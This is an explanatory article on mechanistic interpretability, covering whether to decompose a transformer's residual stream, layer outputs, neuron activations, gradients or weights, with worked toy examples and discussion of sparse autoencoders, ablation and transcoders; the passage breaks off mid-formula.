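# Choosing what to decompose in a neural network: activations, layer outputs, gradients or weights

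## The parts of a network that can be decomposed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody knows in advance what procedure those weights will implement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of finding out into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

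Researchers still disagree about how to divide a network into parts. The architecture defines some parts, such as layers and neurons, but many of these are involved in several unrelated tasks, so researchers also look for parts that the architecture does not define. They also disagree about which object to decompose, which could be the network's running state, the vector that each layer adds to that state, the neurons inside a layer, the gradients that link internal values to an output, or the weights.

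The choice of what to decompose determines what an investigation can find. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched the language model Llama 3.1 8B for the parts that make its verbs agree with their subjects. Each layer contains a block called an MLP. They needed about 100 times fewer parts when they looked at the values just before the block's last matrix multiplication than when they looked at the values just after it.

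### One layer, step by step

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

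A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. Write r_i for the state at position i as it enters the layer. Each attention head computes weights A_ij, which sum to one over j and fix how much position i takes from position j. The block's output at position i is then

a_i = Σ over heads Σ over j of A_ij · W_O W_V r_j

where W_V picks out what to copy and W_O determines where in the receiving state the copy lands. The MLP block comes second and treats every position separately, so the index can go:

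- r_mid = r + a, the state after attention
- h = σ(W_in r_mid + b_in), the MLP activations
- m = W_out h + b_out, the MLP output
- r_next = r_mid + m = r + a + m, the state that enters the next layer

Each entry of h belongs to one neuron. The function σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A row of W_in fixes what a neuron reads from the state, and a column of W_out fixes what it writes back. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The vectors a and m are the layer writes. (Real models also rescale the state before each block reads it, and some, Llama 3 among them, multiply two readings together inside each neuron. Neither detail changes the list of objects.)

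Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream's final state is the embedding plus everything the layers added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded from this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the residual stream is not the fundamental object to study. One can instead multiply out the weights to connect each term of the sum directly to the output.

The last two parts that can be decomposed are gradients and weights. For one output y, such as the score of a single word, the gradient ∂y/∂x is the rate at which y changes when an internal value x changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every internal value. Multiplying a value by its gradient, x · ∂y/∂x, gives a common estimate of how much x contributed to y. Unlike the other parts, the weights stay the same on every input. Sharkey and colleagues emphasize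 this difference, describing activations as what a network's mechanisms act on and the weights, together with the nonlinearities, as the mechanisms themselves.

### A network with two neurons

A toy example gives each of these objects a numerical value. Let the state be (1, 0.5), and let attention add nothing. Neuron 1 reads the first coordinate and writes (0, 2) per unit of activation. Neuron 2 reads the second coordinate with a bias of −1 and writes (1, 0) per unit of activation. Both neurons use ReLU, and the output y is the second coordinate of the new state.

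Neuron 1 receives 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Neuron 2 receives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The MLP output is therefore 1 · (0, 2) + 0 · (1, 0) = (0, 2), the new state is (1, 2.5), and y is 2.5.

| Object | Value here | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New state | (1, 2.5) | Everything that later layers can read | That 2.5 is 0.5 carried over plus 2 just added |
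| Layer write | (0, 2) | What this layer changed | Which neurons made the change |
| MLP activations | (1, 0) | Which neurons were on, and how strongly | What each neuron does to the state |
| Contributions of the new state's coordinates | (0, 2.5) | Which coordinates mattered for y | Anything that matters only for other outputs |
| Weights | Both neurons' rules; neuron 2's are deletable on this input | What would happen on any input | Which rules are in use, until someone supplies an input |

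The write (0, 2) could also be the sum of (0, 5) from one neuron and (0, −3) from another, and nobody could tell from the write alone. Contributions depend on where they are measured. The first coordinate equals 1 both before and after the layer, but it contributes 2 to the output before the layer, through neuron 1, and nothing afterward, because y no longer depends on that coordinate.

Whether a weight can be deleted depends on the input and on what the researcher wants to preserve. On the state (1, 2), neuron 2 switches on and the new state is (2, 4). Deleting its weights would give (1, 4) instead. The output y is 4 either way, but a later layer that reads the first coordinate would receive a different number.

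If we rotate the axes of the state by 45 degrees and adjust the matrices to compensate, the network computes exactly what it did before. The state becomes roughly (−1.06, 2.47), and the contributions of its two coordinates change from (0, 2.5) to (0.75, 1.75), but the neuron activations are still (1, 0). The residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in a transformer's architecture singles out particular axes, so its individual coordinates need not mean anything. The MLP's neurons do form a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. This encourages meaningful quantities to line up with neurons but does not force them to.

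### Superposition

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a unit that they hope is one meaningful part of a network, typically a direction in one of these vector spaces. No definition is generally accepted. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and leaned towards calling a feature any property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

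Real neurons often fail that standard. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, overlapping features rarely occur together and there is little interference.

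Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The features f₁ and f₂ are independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and only their difference, x = f₁ − f₂, is stored. Reading f₁ as ReLU(x) and f₂ as ReLU(−x) gives the right answer unless both features are present, which happens with probability p². They then cancel, and both seem absent. At p = 0.05, this decoder recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. Three features fit into a plane similarly, at angles of 120 degrees. When one is active, the readings for the other two are negative, and ReLU sets them to zero. If all three are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that from an input with no active features.

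Small networks learn such arrangements in training. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al.) trained a toy model to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were dense, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

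It is less certain how far this carries over to large language models. One structural reason to expect crowding in the residual stream is that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions (Elhage and colleagues, 2021). But polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Two features can be at right angles to each other and still be at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, so that both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. That seems right, and it matters because the most widely used decomposition method builds on this hypothesis.

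### Sparse dictionaries and how to score them

Older techniques such as principal component analysis return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. If superposition is real, that is too few. Sparse dictionary learning looks for a larger set of directions, the dictionary, such that every observed vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on vectors x collected from the model under study:

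- z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), the feature activations
- x̂ = D z + c, the rebuilt vector
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_k|

The columns of D are the dictionary directions. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the original. The second term pushes feature activations towards zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty.

Researchers want to keep L0, the average number of features active at one token position, small. Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly because a tiny change in an activation almost never changes the count, so training instead penalizes the L1 norm, the sum of the activations' absolute values. An SAE could lower this penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the dictionary directions to match, so researchers usually fix those directions at unit length. Even then, the penalty biases activations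 downwards. Some later designs drop it and keep only the k largest activations, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

Sparsity is an assumption about what makes a good part, and the two-neuron network shows how it can be wrong. Suppose the state (1, 2.5) occurred often. An SAE could represent it with a single dictionary direction pointing at it, for an L0 of 1 and an L1 penalty of about 2.7. Using the two coordinate axes would give an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of 3.5. The loss is lower with the single direction, even though the network built that state from a carried-over part and a newly written part.

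Reconstruction error has a related weakness, as it weighs all directions alike. An error of 1 in the first coordinate of the new state leaves the toy output untouched; an equal error in the second coordinate shifts it by 1. Researchers therefore also put the rebuilt vector back into the model and compare the output probabilities. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

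where t runs over the vocabulary, p holds the original probabilities and q the altered ones. It is zero when the two agree. If the original model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.09 with natural logarithms.

The two measures can lead to quite different dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe a case study by Braun and colleagues in which an SAE trained on reconstruction error had 593 features in a cluster around one high-variance direction. A variant trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations had two. Disrupting that direction at every token after the first barely changed the output.

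Imperfect reconstruction noticeably degrades the performance of large models. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When the rebuilt vectors replaced the originals, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Much of the leftover error can be predicted from the original vector, which suggests that these dictionaries systematically miss something.

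An SAE can decompose the residual stream, a layer's output or the neuron activations. Two other families of methods are meant to decompose the computation itself. Transcoders learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, and parameter decomposition splits the weights.

### Testing a part by removing it

A good reconstruction does not prove that the model uses a part. For that, researchers turn to ablation: they remove the part, or fix it at some replacement value, and see what happens to the output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, place the technique within causal mediation analysis, where the indirect effect of a part z on an output measure y is

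IE = y(z at its natural value) − y(z set to a replacement value)

Setting neuron 1 to zero in the toy network lowers the output from 2.5 to 0.5, an effect of 2. But a neuron may rarely be zero in normal use, and the rest of a real network may behave oddly when it is. Many researchers prefer mean ablation, which replaces the part's value with its average over a dataset. If neuron 1 averaged 0.8, mean ablation would lower the output only to 2.1, an effect of 0.4. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the effect of the neuron's whole activity, while the second measures the effect of how its activity on this input differs from its average.

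Ablating parts one at a time takes a separate run for each part, which is slow with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Gradients estimate all the effects together from a single forward and backward pass. For neuron 1, multiplying the activation, 1, by the gradient, 2, gives the exact effect, 2. Near thresholds, the estimate can be wrong. If the output of interest were the *first* coordinate of the new state, its gradient with respect to the old second coordinate would be zero, because neuron 2 is off. Yet raising the old second coordinate from 0.5 to 2 would switch neuron 2 on and add 1 to the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat gradient scores as local approximations, not as causal evidence.

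Ablation can also make an attention head look less important than it is, because other heads sometimes compensate for its removal.

### Three different goals

People disagree about what to decompose partly because they want the decomposition for different purposes. One purpose is to give a faithful account of the computation, in which the parts and their connections match what the network does. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The claim that some decoder can read a property from the network's state is near the bottom. An account that predicts the results of interventions that weren't used to build it is at the top. The first claim is much weaker than the second. For example, a decoder can read the first coordinate of the toy network's new state perfectly, even though that coordinate plays no part in y.

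Causal control of a network does not require a full account of its mechanism. Adding 1 to the second coordinate of the new state raises y by 1, even if the person doing so does not know that neuron 1 exists. Researchers have also found a single direction in the residual stream that can be used to make language models refuse more or fewer requests. Barez and colleagues point out that this does not mean the direction is the only or complete representation of refusal. A correct account of a mechanism, in turn, may not provide a reliable way to change the behaviour, because other parts may compensate and an edit that works in one setting may not work in another.

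Mueller and colleagues argue that the best unit depends on the goal. Whole layers are few and easy to test, so they suit a first search, but they explain little. Neurons are easy to list and are already part of the model, though many are polysemantic. Arbitrary directions can capture concepts that no single neuron isolates, but there are infinitely many of them, and finding the useful ones usually requires training extra parameters.

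The third goal is use in safety work. A monitor for deception has to use little compute, rarely raise false alarms and stay accurate on inputs unlike those its designers tested. If the concept is known beforehand, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples may do that job better than any decomposition. Auditing for unknown problems is harder. Behavioural tests can confirm that a dangerous capability is present but never that it is absent, and Barez and colleagues count proving absence among the tasks that most need a look inside the model. An incomplete decomposition is weak evidence of absence, because the capability may be in the part it failed to reconstruct.

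## The case for decomposing the residual stream

Each layer's output reaches later layers only through the residual stream. The state at a token position therefore contains everything later layers can read about that position, so a researcher can look there to see what information is available halfway through a model. The state keeps only the sum of what earlier layers wrote, and one layer can cancel what another wrote before it, so *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes a little too far in treating the state as a full record of what the model has worked out about the current token so far. But a single dictionary for the state still covers everything that survives from all the earlier writes.

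Several layers may also contribute to the same feature. Suppose the MLPs in layers 3 and 5 each add 0.5 along some direction. An SAE trained on the residual stream after layer 5 receives the full 1.0, whereas an SAE trained on either MLP's output receives only 0.5, which the sparsity penalty may push to zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) calls this spreading of a feature "cross-layer superposition" and gives it as one reason for decomposing the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Another reason is that the stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP has neurons, so its SAEs take less compute to train and run.

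### Millions of features from a production model

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes on the residual stream at the middle layer of a large model, where they expected to find abstract features. The same team had decomposed a one-layer transformer eight months earlier, but nobody knew whether the method would work on a much larger model.

| Dictionary size | Dead features | Features left (approx.) |
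|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

"Dead" here means that a feature was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A dictionary 32 times as large therefore yielded only about 11 times as many live features. In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The rebuilt vectors explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, which left up to 35% unexplained.

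Many of the features were abstract. One became active at a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not at the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and other programming errors. When Templeton and colleagues held it at three times its normal maximum while the model read correct code, the model produced an error message. When they held it at a large negative value while the model read code with a bug, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. They also used an addition feature to make the model report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3.

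Most of the features did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. When Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, proposed explanations and then used them to predict activations, its predictions were also more accurate for 100 random features than for 100 random neurons. These tests show how well people or models can describe a part, but not how many parts a circuit needs at each site, or whether the features reflect the model or the text that passes through it.

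SAEs at this scale are now routine. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs were trained on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but only the residual stream SAEs have up to a million features. Anthropic also still uses SAEs. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outline of the company's methods, describes one trained at a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

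One practical problem is the amount of output. With 100 active features per token, a transcript of 10,000 tokens gives a million activations to look through, many of them about syntax. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports training an SAE on states averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. A model acting as judge preferred these features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking out the right turn from a set of ten, with 74% correct against 95% for ordinary features.

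### Why neighbouring layers repeat each other

Each layer adds to the state instead of replacing it, so consecutive states are similar. We can measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the state has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 3, the old and new states have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Because the vectors are so similar, two SAEs trained separately on consecutive states learn many of the same directions.

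*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used this to trace where features come from. For each feature of the state after a layer, it looked for the closest dictionary direction in the previous state, in the attention output and in the MLP output. A close match only in the previous state suggests that the feature was already there, and one only in the attention or MLP output suggests that the layer created it. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, new features became rarer after layer 18, and most features carried over from the previous state.

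Describing the whole model means dealing with these copies. When McDougall and colleagues joined single-layer dictionaries into larger ones covering several layers, they kept getting features on different layers for roughly the same concept, and had to write a procedure to skip the duplicates. The overlap also shows up in interventions. In experiments on Gemma-2-9B, *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that a direction from layer 28 steered the model about as strongly when added to the state at earlier layers.

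In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on the states from all layers of a model, so that the same feature could be active at any depth. Over millions of tokens, individual features were active at several layers, but for any single token a feature was often active at only one. The researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and then stay on. Part of the reason they often didn't may be that the SAEs kept only the 32 largest activations for each vector, so a feature whose direction is still in the state is dropped once 32 others have larger activations. In larger models, states at neighbouring layers were more similar and features stayed active across more layers.

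Similar directions are also a poor guide to how one feature produces another. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) examined triples of features, with one from the state before a layer, one from that layer's MLP output and one from the state afterwards. They removed the MLP feature at tokens where it and the earlier state feature were both active, and counted the effect as strong if the later feature changed by at least two standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model, they found 38,125 strong effects. In 88% of these, neither of the two earlier features had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one, so a search using that threshold would have missed the link.

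A partial check on Gemma-3-4B gave a lower figure, 53.6%, and many of the strongest effects there could be identified from the MLP feature's direction alone. So the size of the gap may depend a lot on the model, the layer and the SAEs. There is still reason to expect some gap, because a feature becomes active when the state crosses a threshold, and two directions that each point only slightly towards the feature can together move the state across. Dictionaries for the state before and after a layer can show that a feature is new, but explaining how it arose requires another method.

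### Decomposing only what an earlier layer cannot predict

If most of a later state is old information, one can subtract the old information first. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, do this with a regression. They select a few layers and fit a matrix A and a vector c that predict each selected state from the previous selected one:

- r_later ≈ A r_earlier + c
- remainder = r_later − (A r_earlier + c)

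An SAE then learns to rebuild the rescaled remainder. To recover the full state, one predicts it from the rebuilt earlier state and adds the rebuilt remainder. Poduval and colleagues call this a residualized SAE, or ReSAE. They compared it with ordinary SAEs on Pythia-1.4B at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, and on Gemma-2-9B at intervals of four, six or eight layers. Every dictionary had 65,536 features.

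The hardest test replaces the states at all selected layers with their reconstructions in a single model run. Each replacement changes the input to later layers, so errors can build up. A ReSAE is partly protected against this because it subtracts the part of each state predicted from the reconstructed earlier state before encoding the rest.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, Pythia | 82–90% | 78–86% |
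| Average closest match between dictionary directions, Pythia, 80 active features | 0.222 | 0.189 |
| Rise in cross-entropy with all selected layers replaced, Gemma | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |
| Accuracy when one feature predicts a label, Gemma | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| Removing a spurious cue, Pythia, 160 active features (higher is better) | +0.035 | −0.022 |

Cross-entropy is the model's average prediction error on the next token. ReSAEs roughly halved the rise in cross-entropy on Gemma. On Pythia, they explained less variance but recovered more of the model's performance when each SAE received the original states. This is good evidence against ranking dictionaries by reconstruction error alone. The damage is still severe, since with natural logarithms, a rise of 0.74 means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token falls by more than half.

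Ordinary SAEs sometimes beat ReSAEs. When Poduval and colleagues replaced all four Pythia layers in a single run, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active features, and ReSAEs overtook them only at 160 active features. Ordinary SAEs also usually did better on the test in the last row of the table, which removes the features tied to a misleading cue and checks whether a classifier still gets the task right. These comparisons also have a small problem in how they count active features. A ReSAE rebuilds each later state partly from the features of all the earlier selected layers, so at the fourth Pythia layer it can draw on four times as many active features as an ordinary SAE for that layer.

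A more basic problem is that a layer can change the state in a way that is still predictable from the earlier state. In the two-neuron network from the background above, as long as the first coordinate is positive and the second stays below 1, neuron 2 is off and neuron 1 behaves linearly. The state (x₁, x₂) becomes (x₁, x₂ + 2x₁). A regression predicts this perfectly, so the remainder is zero and a ReSAE has nothing to represent, even though neuron 1 added 2x₁ to the second coordinate. ReSAEs therefore remove whatever a layer computes linearly, along with what it copies. Poduval and colleagues acknowledge a version of this worry, that a stronger predictor might discard information useful for interpretation.

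### The part of the state that is not sparse

Despite the sparsity penalty, SAEs regularly contain "dense" features, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These features are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them, and they might be a by-product of training.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested that suspicion at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the state vectors, then trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse features, the new SAE learned dense features again. The density therefore comes from something in the state, and longer training did not reduce it.

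Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because an SAE's feature activations cannot be negative. A quantity that is +3 on some tokens and −3 on others needs one feature for each sign, and one or the other can be active on nearly every token.

Some of these quantities have an obvious use. Sun and colleagues found dense features for the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which a model needs at every token to predict when a full stop is due. Other dense features track parts of speech, or raise the probability of next tokens that start with a certain letter. The use of another group is less obvious, because its features lie along directions that have almost no effect on the final matrix's output. Removing one pair of these features still made the model's predictions more confident. The model rescales its state before applying the final matrix, so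 a large component in one of these directions shrinks all the others and flattens the probabilities. When Sun and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the effect mostly disappeared.

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, propose to stop forcing this part of the state into a sparse dictionary. They add a second path alongside the SAE:

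x̂ = D z + c + U V x

V compresses the state to a small set of numbers and U expands them again, with no sparsity penalty. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the state has 2,304 dimensions, a bottleneck of 24 numbers reduced the number of dense features by up to 84%. The remaining sparse features also predicted labels better, and removing them had more selective effects.

The model depends heavily on this small dense part. When Deng and colleagues removed it, the cross-entropy rose to 7.5 times its normal value, and accuracy at classifying the topics of exam questions fell from 98.7% to chance. Some of that damage could come from the removal itself, since the part includes coordinates with unusually large values and the model never normally runs without them. But large values alone can't account for the whole effect, because removing the 24 directions of highest variance, which almost coincide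 with the dense part, raised the cross-entropy to only 2.8 times its normal value. Removing the 787 sparse features that aligned best with the dense part raised it to only 2.9 times, which suggests that an ordinary SAE spreads the same information over many more features.

The bottleneck produces a cleaner dictionary of sparse features but leaves unexplained the component it absorbs, which the model can hardly do without. Like the residual stream, the bottleneck's 24 numbers have no privileged basis, so they need not mean anything individually. *Gemma Scope 2* instead adds a training penalty on features that are active too often. If Sun and colleagues are right about where density comes from, that penalty may hide the dense part among sparse features without making it any sparser in the model.

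### More firing features, few more causally active ones

A feature can fire without influencing the output, so *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) calls for an intervention before any causal claim. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) asked how many of the extra features in a larger dictionary measurably influence the output. They used seven SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 features and about the same L0.

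A feature counted as firing if it was active on more than one token in 10,000. To find the causally active ones, Sarkar and Deka gave each feature i a score:

score_i = average over inputs of |f_i · ∂L/∂f_i|

Here f_i is the feature's activation and L is the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs. They set the threshold so that the top 2% of features in the smallest dictionary (328) passed, then applied the same threshold to the larger dictionaries. As the dictionary grew 64-fold, the number of firing features rose 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566, but the number of causally active features rose only 4.35-fold, to 1,427.

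Sarkar and Deka take this to mean that a layer has a limited number of directions that affect the output, and that larger dictionaries mostly add detail that doesn't affect it. They estimate the limit at about 1,990 directions, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4,225. The number of causally active features doesn't rise smoothly with each doubling of the dictionary: 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763, 1,427. Measured from the low point of 171, a 16-fold larger dictionary gave 8.3 times as many of these features, which looks much less like a limit.

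The scoring rule may produce part of the gap. Suppose a feature has an effect of 1 on 1% of inputs, so it scores 0.01. A larger dictionary might split it into ten specialized features, each with the same effect on 0.1% of inputs and so scoring 0.001. With a threshold of 0.005, the count drops from one to zero, even though the ten features together have as much influence as the original. Holding L0 constant makes this more likely, since 64 times as many features then share the same number of activations per token. Sarkar and Deka suspect that such splitting caused the dip in their counts.

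The result reverses when L0 is not held constant. In the standard series of SAEs for this layer, where larger dictionaries have more active features per token, the count rose 88-fold, from 328 to 28,801, which is faster than the dictionary grew. Sarkar and Deka reasonably regard this series as confounded, but it shows how much the result depends on holding L0 constant.

The growth in the count also depends on the threshold. A test chosen in advance required the count to grow less than 10-fold at four or more of five thresholds. It did so at three, but grew 12-fold and 21-fold at the two loosest, so the test failed. A second set of thresholds in the same paper gave growth of 4.0- to 4.7-fold, even at a quarter of the original threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth at 0.3 times the original.

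The scores come from gradients on 200 passages of general text. They agreed well with exact interventions that swapped in activations from another input (a rank correlation of 0.84), but poorly with setting features to zero (0.36). A feature that matters for a task absent from those passages also gets a low score. Sarkar and Deka checked this on the small model Pythia-70m, using 56 features that earlier work had linked to subject–verb agreement. The top 5% of scores included 55 of these features on sentences that test agreement, but the method recovered only 4% of them on general text.

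## The case for decomposing what each layer writes

A layer write contains only what one attention or MLP block computed, while the residual stream mixes this with everything from earlier blocks. A dictionary trained on writes should therefore need fewer features for information from earlier blocks. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the outputs of neighbouring MLPs learned separate sets of features, unlike SAEs trained on the residual stream at neighbouring layers. They advise anyone training more than one dictionary to consider the MLPs instead of the residual stream.

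Errors in reconstructing a write also harm the model's predictions less than errors in reconstructing the state. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in two Gemma 2 models. The share of variance left unexplained was about the same at all three sites, but replacing a state with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction error more than replacing a write did. They suspect this is because a write is usually a small part of the state. For example, if a state has length 10, a write has length 3, and each SAE misses 20% of the squared length, the error has length 4.5 in the state but only 1.3 in the write. A small rise in prediction error after replacing one write is therefore weak evidence of a good dictionary, because removing that write entirely might also have raised the error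 only slightly.

### SAEs on MLP and attention outputs

An SAE for an MLP's output is an ordinary SAE with x = m, and its dictionary lists directions that the MLP tends to write. Attention needs more care because the block's output is a sum over heads. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their SAEs one step earlier, on the outputs of all the heads in a layer placed end to end, before the matrix W_O combines them. Each dictionary direction d then consists of one piece per head, and the length of a piece indicates how much that head writes the feature:

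share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / Σ over heads j of ‖d_j‖

If a layer had two heads and a feature's pieces had lengths 3 and 1, the first head would get a share of 75%.

In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, these SAEs had between 3 and 21 active features per token, depending on the layer. They recovered 76% to 99% of the performance the model loses when a layer's attention output is set to zero. This measure accounts for how much each layer matters, so it avoids the problem with small writes. Kissane and colleagues examined 30 random features per layer and found a clear pattern in 80% of them. Across the models they studied, many features completed repeated text. One feature in a two-layer model was active when a token that had earlier preceded "board" appeared again, such as the second "black" in a text that had already mentioned a blackboard.

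Kissane and colleagues then read the ten features with the highest share for each of the 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. This estimate depends on human judgement about what counts as unrelated, and it uses lengths as a proxy for what a head does. If it is even roughly right, few heads can serve as single meaningful parts, even though they are the units that the architecture provides for attention.

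### Words with several meanings

If attention brings in context and the state accumulates it, dictionaries at different sites may differ in how well they separate the senses of a word. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) tests this with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. The paper checks whether the SAE's most active feature at that word is the same in both sentences of each pair.

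They scored the SAEs on specificity and F1 score. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs whose top features differ. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of same-meaning pairs that have a top feature in common) and precision (the share of pairs with a common top feature that have the same meaning). In the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small, the SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP output had higher F1 scores, while the SAE for the attention output had markedly higher specificity. Minegishi and colleagues take this as a sign that attention helps distinguish the meanings.

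The scores do not establish that. If an SAE's top feature differs for 90% of pairs, whatever the words mean, its specificity is 90% and its F1 score is about 0.17, although it doesn't separate meanings at all. Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with random activations gets the highest specificity score, and they recommend reading specificity alongside the other measures. A high F1 score can mislead too. An SAE that always uses one feature for "space" has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 0.67, but a specificity of zero. So the attention SAE may just change its top feature more often than the other two. The three SAEs also had the same sparsity penalty, which doesn't give them the same sparsity if the vectors at the three sites differ in size. Lieberum and colleagues rescale their vectors before training for this reason, having seen sizes vary by orders of magnitude.

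### From rebuilding a write to predicting it

An SAE on an MLP's output shows what the MLP wrote but not what caused it. One could train another SAE on the MLP's input and test which input features cause which output features, but these links all run through the original neurons, and which neurons are active depends on the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an input feature for Polish surnames. Intervening on one sentence may show that the feature activates some output feature, but not whether English surnames would activate the same output feature or whether Polish surnames always do.

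A transcoder avoids the detour through the neurons by learning to imitate the MLP. It works in three steps:

- It receives the MLP's input, r_mid.
- It computes a sparse code, z = ReLU(W_enc r_mid + b_enc), with many more features than the state has dimensions.
- It predicts the MLP's output from the code, m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training minimizes ‖m − m̂‖² + λ Σ |z_k|. An SAE on the same output has the same target, penalty and form, but it computes its code from m instead of r_mid. Computing the code from r_mid gives a sparse model of how the input produces the output, rather than a compression of the output.

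In the two-neuron network, an SAE for MLP outputs could represent the write (0, 2) with a feature that points along the second coordinate. That feature would be just as active if something else had produced the 2. A transcoder has to predict the write from the state (1, 0.5), so it must learn that a positive first coordinate leads to an output along the second, and that rule can be read from its weights. Here the transcoder could just copy neuron 1. Transcoders are trained on real models in the hope that a few active features can stand in for many active neurons.

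Because both ends of a transcoder feature are directions in the residual stream, a link between features in different layers is a simple product. Feature i in an earlier layer contributes

z_i · (d_i · e_j)

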